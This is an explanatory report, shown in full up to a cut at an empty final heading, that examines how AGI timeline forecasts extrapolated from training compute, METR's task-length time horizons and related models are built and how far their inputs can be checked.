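# Can AGI timeline forecasts extrapolated from compute and capability trends be validated?

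## What an extrapolated AGI forecast is made of and what would validate it

An AGI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, though most forecasters use a somewhat stricter or looser definition. Some forecasters survey AI researchers and some consult prediction markets. Others extend a measurable trend, such as the computing power used to train AI systems, to a level they assume is enough for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that estimates from all of these methods have moved earlier over the past five years. It also lists the lack of independent validation of influential models among the field's main weaknesses.

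Extrapolated trends are hard to validate because they combine a measurement with an assumption. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks they can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the headline figures second-hand, from The Information: the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

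Suppose a forecaster holds that AI could take over most software engineering once it can complete tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from a working week of about 40 hours, task length has to grow fiftyfold, which takes between five and six doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is about 20 months, which puts the forecast date in July 2028. Other evaluators can repeat the measurement behind the 40 hours, and anyone can check later whether the doublings continued. But the forecaster could as easily have chosen a month or a century as the threshold instead of a year, and no measurement made in 2026 could have ruled out either.

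### The quantities that forecasters extend

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, the best-known early forecast of this type, was based on training compute and took its thresholds from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. If a new training method gets the same result as the old one with a tenth of the operations, a training run with the new method has ten times the effective compute of an old-method run with the same number of operations. Researchers can estimate the number of operations from the hardware and the running time, but they have to infer the algorithmic gain from model performance, so estimates of effective compute are less certain.

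METR's measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They paid skilled people to attempt software tasks and averaged the times of the successful attempts. They then ran each AI agent about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and in the 2025 data it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A 40-hour horizon therefore means that the agent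 has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human 40 hours, not that it can work alone for 40 hours. It also doesn't cover every kind of 40-hour task, because the tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Anthropic keeps a similar internal index, the AECI. An index score has no unit outside the index, and forecasters usually extend it in points per year instead of doublings. They estimate the time left by dividing the gap between the current score and the score that counts as AGI by the yearly gain. Choosing that AGI score is, if anything, harder than choosing a task length. Hong (2026) tested six models on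 tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them, including the two models with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Four inputs and one formula

Whatever the quantity, the forecaster needs a starting level, a growth rate, a curve shape and a threshold. The threshold is the value of the measured quantity at which the forecaster assumes the event has arrived. For steady growth, in which every doubling takes as long as the one before, the four combine in one line:

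time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. The table below applies the formula to time horizons, starting from 40 hours, a rough conversion of "about a work week". It compares the recent doubling time of 3.6 months with the seven months that METR (2026) gave for the whole record since GPT-2 in 2019. The last two columns change the shape of the curve by starting with a 3.6-month doubling and making each later one shorter or longer than the one before by an illustrative 10%.

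| Threshold | Doublings needed | Steady, 3.6 months | Steady, 7 months | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months | 16 months | 26 months |
| 100 work-years (200,000 hours) | 12.3 | 44 months | 86 months | 26 months | 80 months |

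The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so even a large error in the threshold has a limited effect on the date. The effect is smaller when AI improves faster. A forecaster who sets the threshold a hundred times too low misses 6.6 doublings, which makes the forecast two years too early at the faster rate and nearly four years too early at the slower rate.

The doubling time multiplies the logarithm, so the forecast wait grows in proportion to it. For a threshold of 100 work-years, moving from the faster rate to the slower one adds 42 months. Disagreement about the threshold has to be very large to matter as much. At the faster rate, raising the threshold 1,200-fold, from one work-month to 100 work-years, adds only 37 months. When growth is fast and the threshold is far off, a forecaster gains more from estimating the rate precisely than from refining the threshold.

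That conclusion holds only if the threshold is a finite time horizon, which it may not be. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses time horizons in its models to estimate how much effective compute automated coding would need. In the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon does. An AI might complete well-specified tasks of any length and still fail at parts of a job that can't be specified in advance. In that case, the formula cannot produce a date, however fast the horizon grows.

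The shape of the curve matters much more for distant thresholds than for near ones, where it has little effect. If growth is superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less time than the last, the forecast reaches 100 work-years in 26 months on the table's assumptions, and every finite horizon within 36. Lifland and colleagues report that forecasters disagree strongly about whether to expect such growth and arrive at vastly different dates as a result.

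METR prefers the steady exponential because it fitted the record from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR rejects the S-shaped logistic curve partly because it sees no sign that growth is slowing. The early part of an S-curve also looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data there lead to very different estimates of where growth will level off.

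*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Outside that range, equal multiples of human time add nearly equal difficulty, which supports extrapolating from hours to days. Whether this holds from a work-week to a work-year is a guess. METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it used before November 2026.

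### Level error and slope error

Misstating the measured quantity by a constant factor (a level error) affects the forecast date very differently from misstating how fast it grows (a slope error).

An error in the level of the measured horizon shifts the forecast date for every threshold by the same amount. If the true horizon is a tenth of the measured one, reaching each threshold in the table takes 3.3 more doublings, or 12 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. Kwa and colleagues relied on this when they argued that their trend would hold even if their absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten. They were also more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises the estimates for all models together.

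Errors of this size are quite possible. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). At the faster rate, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take about 13 months.

The gap is larger between METR's estimate and results from work inside a company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time is then somewhere around two or three hours, less than a tenth of METR's working week. Part of the gap could come from whose hours are counted. METR times people who are new to the task, and when Kwa and colleagues tested fixes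 to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's hours are those of researchers who already know the code, this difference may explain much of the gap. Otherwise, METR's figure overstates what AI can do at work by an order of magnitude, and forecasts that start from it are about a year too early.

An error in a trend's slope shifts the forecast date in proportion to how far the trend is extrapolated. If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months when the relevant one is seven, the forecast date for a work-month horizon is 7 months too early, and the date for a horizon of 100 work-years is 42 months too early. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam alleges an error of this type. He argues that at an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than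 extrapolations of METR's chart would imply.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check at a lower success rate. In March its agents succeeded on 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they succeeded on 35% of tasks twice as long, so at these low success rates the horizon more than doubled in seven months. Naam may still be right about the 80% success rate. The growth rate could depend on the success rate required, in which case a forecaster has to say which success rate the threshold refers to before choosing a slope.

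### Which event the forecast dates

A threshold marks a particular event, and people often mean different events by "AGI". The AI Futures Project separates three milestones. An automated coder (AC) is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Only TED-AI clearly reaches AGI in the sense of doing nearly all cognitive work, and it exceeds that standard because it has to beat top experts, not just match ordinary people.

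The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, but gives top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the forecaster. Either forecast could be reported as the group's date for AGI.

Survey forecasts can vary widely with the definition of the milestone. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047. The median for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to use, was 2116, 69 years later, though casual readers might well treat the two as the same event. Even with the definition held fixed, the wording of the question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

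The RAND review uses "AGI" to mean a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* uses the term to mean AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers, and argues that METR's 2025 paper provides little information about when such AI will arrive.

Some forecasters disagree even when they define the event the same way. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses the AI Futures Project's own terms and still puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at under 50%. But a SAR date and a survey date for the full automation of labour differ mostly because they refer to different events, so checking either date would not settle the other.

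### What "validate" can mean

People use the word for at least four achievements, and a forecast can have some without the others.

The weakest form of validation is checking that the code does what its builders say it does. Passing this check establishes nothing about AI, but the check still matters. In March 2026, METR had to correct a mistake in its statistical method that had affected its published time horizons.

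The next check is fit to past data, and the steady exponential does well on it. Kwa and colleagues also left out their shortest tasks, fitted the trend to 2023–2025 alone, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019. But a good fit is weak evidence for any one curve when several curves can fit the data well.

An out-of-sample test is more demanding because it compares the model's prediction with data that weren't used to build it. The AI Futures Project has published two such comparisons, and its forecasts did poorly in both, in opposite directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Then in November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from a METR study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less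 than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

Finally, AGI may arrive on the forecast date. The public usually means this by a validated forecast, but it is weaker evidence for the model than it appears. One forecaster might combine the 3.6-month doubling time with a threshold of 100 work-years, while another combines the seven-month doubling time with a threshold of one work-year. Their forecast dates would be 44 and 40 months away. If AGI arrived in the spring of 2030, both could claim to have been about right, although their thresholds differ a hundredfold and at least one of them has the growth rate badly wrong. Measurements taken along the way would distinguish the two models far better than the arrival date would.

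Earth scientists have argued over the same vocabulary. In a 1994 paper in Science, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz discussed the verification, validation and confirmation of numerical models, such as those hydrologists use for groundwater. They used "verify" to mean establishing that a model is true, and held that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a proof in logic, where everything relevant is stated. Natural systems are open, because modellers never have all the parameters and have to simplify or average processes they cannot observe in full.

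When the output of such a model agrees with observation, the model may be right, but two errors may also have cancelled out, or a different model might have agreed just as well. Concluding that the model is true because its prediction came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Agreement can confirm a model to a greater or lesser degree, but never completely. Oreskes and her co-authors still thought models were useful for testing ideas and finding out which assumptions matter, but they warned against presenting them to the public as validated.

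AI development is at least as open a system as an aquifer, since investment, chip supply, new algorithms and government policy all affect the trend from outside. Sarma and colleagues add that AI forecasts can change what they predict, a problem hydrologists mostly avoid. It is therefore reasonable to ask for partial confirmation of an AGI forecast, but not for verification. Each input can be checked separately, and the checks become possible at different times.

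Evaluators can check the starting level now, within the wide margins already described. Checking the growth rate takes a year or two, sometimes less. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours at the median and about 40 hours at the 80th percentile. By early March, after the measurement of Claude Opus 4.6, she judged this forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The time horizon of a working week reported in November matches her 80th percentile.

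A confirmed growth rate can also go out of date. METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The curve's shape can be checked the same way, but only over the range already observed. The three curves in the table that start at 3.6 months reach a work-month within about a month of each other, but they reach 100 work-years up to 54 months apart. Because measurement noise is so large, early data are of little use for choosing among them.

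The remaining assumption, the threshold, can be tested in principle, but not before the event. If an automated coder appears, evaluators can measure its time horizon that day and compare it with the thresholds people named. Until then, a threshold is like a guess at the load that will break a bridge of a new design. Engineers do not dismiss such guesses as meaningless, but they want to know what each guess is based on, since they cannot wait for the bridge to fall.

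Some parts of these forecasts may remain untestable even after the forecast dates have passed. AC and SAR depend on what a company would prefer if it had to choose between its staff and its AI. Companies are unlikely to face exactly that choice, so observers could disagree for years about whether either milestone has been reached. Lifland and colleagues also assume in their SAR forecast that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If governments or companies do, no later observation can establish whether SAR would otherwise have arrived in 2027.

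## Forecasts from training compute and the case for them

Nobody has measured how much training compute AGI needs, and the people who build compute forecasts do not claim otherwise. They argue that anyone who names a date makes some assumption about that amount, stated or not. A critic can examine only the date if a forecaster says "around 2050" on instinct, but if the forecaster publishes a compute requirement, a hardware price trend and a spending trend, the critic can replace the one number that looks wrong and see how far the date moves.

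The Bio Anchors report is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. She wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and released it with the code, a spreadsheet for readers to fill in, and conservative and aggressive versions of her own forecast. In the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the inputs were uncertain and pointed readers to a tool that showed other people's forecasts for those inputs.

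A commenter on that post compared Cotra's framework to a climate model, and rival methods to extending a temperature graph or polling people with loosely relevant qualifications. The commenter also argued that the framework assumes very little. Someone who thinks data will limit AI more than compute will can still use it, by entering a much higher compute requirement and replacing the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. The commenter concluded that forecasters should build their own version of the model rather than average its date with dates from other methods.

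This is a better argument for the framework than for any particular forecast made with it. A framework compatible with any compute requirement cannot be wrong, so only a version with specific numbers can be tested. Climate modellers can also compare their output with decades of temperature records, whereas nobody has yet seen how much compute a transformative AI model takes. Sarma and colleagues also draw the comparison with climate models, but as a standard still to be met. They want compute-based models to face similar adversarial scrutiny, including systematic comparison of predictions with outcomes.

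### How Bio Anchors estimates the compute requirement

Cotra asked when an AI project could first afford to train a transformative model, one that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This milestone is defined by impact, so it could come before or after AI matches people at nearly all cognitive work. She split the question into how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms and when someone could pay for it.

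Trends in prices and budgets help estimate the cost. To estimate the compute requirement, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into producing a brain. The answer depends on what counts as producing one, so she made six estimates, which she called biological anchors.

The lowest estimate starts from the computation a human brain performs in one lifetime. Cotra's central estimate is that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she allowed a billion seconds, or 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. She then raised the estimate about a thousandfold because AI learns much less efficiently than people do. GPT-3's training text, for example, would take a person about 100 lifetimes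 to read. She called the size of this adjustment somewhat arbitrary.

At the other extreme, the evolution anchor is the total computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons evolved. Cotra estimated that this took about 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm, some 10⁴ FLOP per second. Multiplying these three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

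Three more anchors start from the brain's processing speed and use what researchers know about training neural networks:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs while processing as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra centred it on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for less efficient design. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. She centred it on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. K and α describe how the amount of training data grows with the number of parameters. She estimated both from existing models, putting α at about 0.8.

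H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. (It is unrelated to METR's time horizon.) A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while a model that learns to run a research project might need months of experience before it gets any. Cotra considered every value from one second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty, so she divided the range into short, medium and long horizons. Each step up multiplies the horizon by 1,000 and the median compute requirement by about 300.

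The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon but far fewer parameters (7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome). The table shows the weights from Cotra's report and the medians from Epoch AI's 2022 summary of it.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Learning about as efficient as a person's, with an adjustment | 10²⁸ | 5% |
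| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Search about as efficient as natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
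| None of these | More compute than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

Cotra did use evidence to exclude some low compute requirements. AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million to train. She reasoned that if a similar amount of compute were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have paid to train one. She therefore gave requirements below 10²³ FLOP almost no probability and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions towards the top of the range. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The same reasoning can be repeated whenever a larger training run fails to produce transformative AI, but it sets only a lower limit on the compute required.

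Cotra also tested the genome anchor by comparing mice with humans. Their genomes are about the same length, so if genome size determined the training cost, training a model the size of a mouse brain to pick up new video games quickly should cost a little over $2 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build systems that learn new skills this quickly. Cotra counted this as substantial evidence against the anchor, but she still gave it 10% weight because it might indicate how much of the training would need long-horizon experience.

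The other weights depend more on judgement. Cotra regarded the long-horizon anchor as a naive default that errs on the cautious side, and thought there was an 80% chance that it or an anchor requiring less compute would be enough. She put the most weight on the medium horizon because a model that learns from hours or days of experience should do much more valuable work than one limited to seconds or minutes. She acknowledged that people with different intuitions might choose different weights.

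### From a compute requirement to a probability for each year

Cotra extended three trends to estimate when a project could afford the compute. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She based this ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

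Together these trends give the effective compute a project could afford in any year. The probability for that year is the chance that the requirement is no higher:

probability = sum over anchors of (weight × share of the anchor's range that is affordable)

A simplified version of this forecast assumes that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and that spending stops growing at $300 billion, about 1% of US GDP. It uses about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, based on AlphaStar's price. It also assumes that better algorithms halve the compute required every three years, with no limit, and that each anchor's estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

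By 2050, a dollar buys about 4,000 times as much computation as in 2020, so $300 billion pays for 1.2 × 10³² FLOP. Algorithms are also about 1,000 times more efficient, so this is equivalent to 1.3 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods. That amount covers nearly all of the lifetime anchor's range, 89% of the short-horizon range, 80% of the genome range, 60% of the medium-horizon range, 22% of the long-horizon range and 1% of the evolution range. Multiplying each share by its weight and adding the results gives 52%.

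The full model gives an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It reaches 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The simplified version reaches 50% in 2049, close enough to the full model to show what happens when the weights change.

| Weights | Year the probability reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| Cotra's weights | 2049 |
| Short horizon cut to 15%, long horizon raised to 20% | 2051 |
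| All the weight on long horizon and evolution moved to short horizon | 2041 |
| "None of these" raised to 25%, all others cut in proportion | 2054 |
| One third on long horizon and everything cheaper, one third on evolution, one third on "none of these" | 2086 |

Small changes to the weights make little difference to the forecast date. The 2051 date uses the weights in Epoch AI's summary, which differ from those in Cotra's report, but the difference shifts the date by less than two years. Even moving a quarter of the total weight to the short horizon brings the date forward by only eight years.

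The last two rows are more troubling for the forecast because Cotra did not consider the views behind them unreasonable. She wrote that one could defend a probability closer to 25% that none of the anchors would be enough. She could also see how someone might give only about a one-in-three chance that the long-horizon anchor, or one requiring less compute, would be enough, though her own estimate was 80%. If the remaining probability is split as in the table, the median moves to 2086. Even that is probably too early, because the simplified version leaves out her limits on algorithmic progress.

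The medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart. Each order of magnitude takes less than three years to cover at first, four and a half years once spending reaches its ceiling in about 2041, and longer still after hardware prices stop falling. The lifetime median becomes affordable in 2027 and the evolution median in about 2085. Where the forecast falls between those dates depends on the weights given to the anchors, and nothing measured in 2020 could settle most of those weights.

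Cotra's estimates varied widely even for the near term. The probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% in her conservative version, 18% in her best guess, and 45% in her aggressive version.

### The caveats that came with the report

Cotra cautioned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress, which people could measure, than on any of the model's other three main components (the compute requirement, hardware prices and spending). Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes the passage, in which she also explains how she chose her figure for algorithmic progress.

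Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. By the end of that period, the best model needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress towards a transformative model, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined benchmark but not for a kind of model nobody has trained. She therefore lengthened the halving time to two or three years, but noted that there was "massive room for judgment" in how much to lengthen it.

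The adjustment was reasonable, but it mattered more than most changes to the weights. In the simplified version, using the unadjusted 16 months moves the median from 2049 to 2039. Later estimates put algorithmic progress even higher, at about threefold per year according to Astral Codex Ten. This supports the builders' case in one respect, because Cotra had published the number and her reasons for it, so critics could identify it as the main error and recalculate, which they could not have done from the date alone.

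She had spent less time on the evolution anchor than on any other. She could see ways to improve on natural selection, such as smaller populations and clearer fitness signals, which would have lowered the estimate. She left it unchanged, partly because she might have undercounted evolution's computation elsewhere, and called this an easy fudge. She also thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because it ignored unforeseen obstacles such as regulation. She thought it understated the chance in the distant future, because researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

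AGI might be reachable with less compute than the forecast assumes, which supports a more modest reading of the forecast as a bound on timelines rather than a precise date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky says he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method very useful. He was running Open Philanthropy at the time, so he was not a disinterested judge. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method and expected AI to arrive sooner.

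Epoch AI argues that the year in which training one enormous model becomes affordable is a soft upper limit on the arrival date of transformative AI, because such training is an unusually brute-force way to reach it. But if transformative AI needs more compute than even the highest anchor estimate, or if something other than compute limits AI progress, it could arrive much later than that.

### Davidson's gap between partial and full automation

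Bio Anchors assumes that algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper at a set pace, regardless of what AI can do. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) built a model in which AI affects how quickly AI improves. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. That endpoint is close to this report's definition of AGI.

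To use the model, a forecaster chooses the effective compute needed for AI that can do every cognitive task, then decides how much less would be enough for 20% of those tasks. Davidson assumes that capabilities rise continuously between these two thresholds as training compute grows and algorithms improve, as he explains in a companion post with the same title. As AI takes over more tasks, it also does more of the research that improves chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and the remaining tasks come within reach sooner.

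Most of this acceleration comes late because the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the speed-up until very few of them are left. Suppose AI does a fifth of the tasks in a research project instantly and for free, and the staff move to the remaining four fifths. The project then runs at most 1.25 times as fast. With half the tasks automated, it can run up to twice as fast, and with 90% automated, up to ten times as fast.

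According to Astral Codex Ten's account of his report, Davidson estimated that the transition from 20% to full automation would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Suppose that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. That increase would take about 11 years at the growth rate in the simplified version of Bio Anchors before spending reaches its ceiling. For it to take three years, effective compute would have to grow more than twentyfold per year. A forecaster who assumes a smaller compute gap between the two needs much less acceleration, so the forecast depends as much on the estimated gap as on the feedback.

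The feedback also affects the arrival date. In Astral Codex Ten's later review, Davidson's version moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

His model is in one way easier to check than Cotra's, because it describes what should happen before full automation. If observers could measure the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, they could see how fast it rises with effective compute and revise the gap to match. But there is no agreed measure of that share, which includes every task AI could readily do and may be much larger than the share employers use it for. And a good fit up to 50% would not show that the last few per cent of tasks take no more compute than he assumes.

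Outsiders have been able to challenge the model's details, which is a reason given for making models explicit. Trent Kannegieter studied the report and gave Davidson five independent arguments for later median dates. Davidson encouraged him to publish them.

### A threshold from the length of indistinguishable text

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a different source for the threshold in 2023. Their Direct Approach uses no comparison with brains or evolution. It starts from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow:

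loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. Researchers fit the other values to existing models. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because human writing is never fully predictable. The difference between the loss and E therefore measures how much the model's writing differs from human writing.

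Now imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. An ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely each token is from either source, gains evidence on average at a rate equal to that difference. A human judge extracts less from each token and needs a longer text, by some factor s:

length of text needed = s × ln(odds) ÷ (loss − E)

The odds express how sure the judge wants to be. Suppose the loss is 0.01 above E and the judge wants odds of nine to one. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, and dividing it by 0.01 shows that an ideal judge needs about 220 tokens. If a human judge needs 50 times as many, that is 11,000 tokens, roughly the length of a research paper.

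The forecaster runs this calculation in reverse. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that a model could do the work of writing research papers if it could write texts of that length that a competent judge couldn't tell from a scientist's. So the forecaster chooses a length, calculates how small the loss must be for the model's texts to pass as a scientist's at that length, and uses the scaling law to find the training compute that would achieve it. Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound on the compute needed, because a model might do the same work well while writing in a recognisably different way.

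Epoch AI combines this requirement with projections of algorithmic progress, investment, and the cost and availability of compute. With default settings based on past trends, its model gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050. Epoch AI calls the model a simple extrapolation and presents this result as what follows if current trends continue.

Researchers can test more of the inputs here than in Bio Anchors. They can check a scaling law against each new model, at least within the range of compute already used, and they can measure s by asking people to tell human text from AI text. The step from imitation to ability is untested. A published paper records the results of a research project but leaves out most of the failed experiments and the reasons for abandoning them, so a model might learn to write convincing papers without being able to do the research.

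The choice of length also has a large effect on the date. For a well-balanced training run, DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling law implies that the difference between the loss and E shrinks roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Making the indistinguishable text ten times longer then takes nearly five million times as much compute, and a tenfold error in s has the same effect. At the growth rate in the simplified version of Bio Anchors before spending reaches its ceiling, either change moves the date by 18 years. Requiring a text as long as a book instead of a research paper changes the date by more than any set of weights in the table except the one that moved it to 2086.

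## Forecasts from the length of tasks AI can complete and the case for them

Compute forecasts start from what goes into a model, whereas METR's time horizon measures what a trained model can do, in hours of skilled human work. Since 2025, it has given forecasters another way to estimate how much compute a milestone requires. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project argues that extrapolating measured performance gives better evidence about that requirement than comparing AI with the brain. Forecasters who use this method still have to choose a threshold, but they choose a task length instead of a number of operations, and most people have a better sense of what a year of programming involves than of what 10³⁴ FLOP could achieve.

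### From human timings to a horizon

METR's original suite had 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps in programming work, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, and take between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the remaining seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes a skilled person about nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes about eight hours.

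Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours of work. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks but only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so an attempt that someone gave up on after ten hours doesn't affect it. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human timings.

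Each AI attempt counts as a pass or a fail. On most of the longer tasks, the pass mark is the score the human had to reach. On the eight-hour research problems, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR then fits the logistic curve described earlier to each AI's results, adjusting only two numbers.

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, a fifth as long. Those two values determine the whole curve. The AI should succeed on 36% of four-hour tasks and 12% of 20-hour tasks, and it should reach 95% only on tasks of about four minutes or less. METR has too few tasks to check the curve at such high success rates.

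The curve also averages over very different tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks 90 minutes to three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate therefore largely reflected a mix of tasks it could and couldn't do.

Daniel Kokotajlo points out in the AI Futures Project post that, because one curve is fitted to tasks of all lengths, an AI that gets better at some tasks and worse at none can receive a lower horizon. If it improves only on short tasks, for example, the fitted curve gets steeper and may cross 50% at a shorter length. Kokotajlo guesses that this makes little difference in practice.

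### The series and its doubling times

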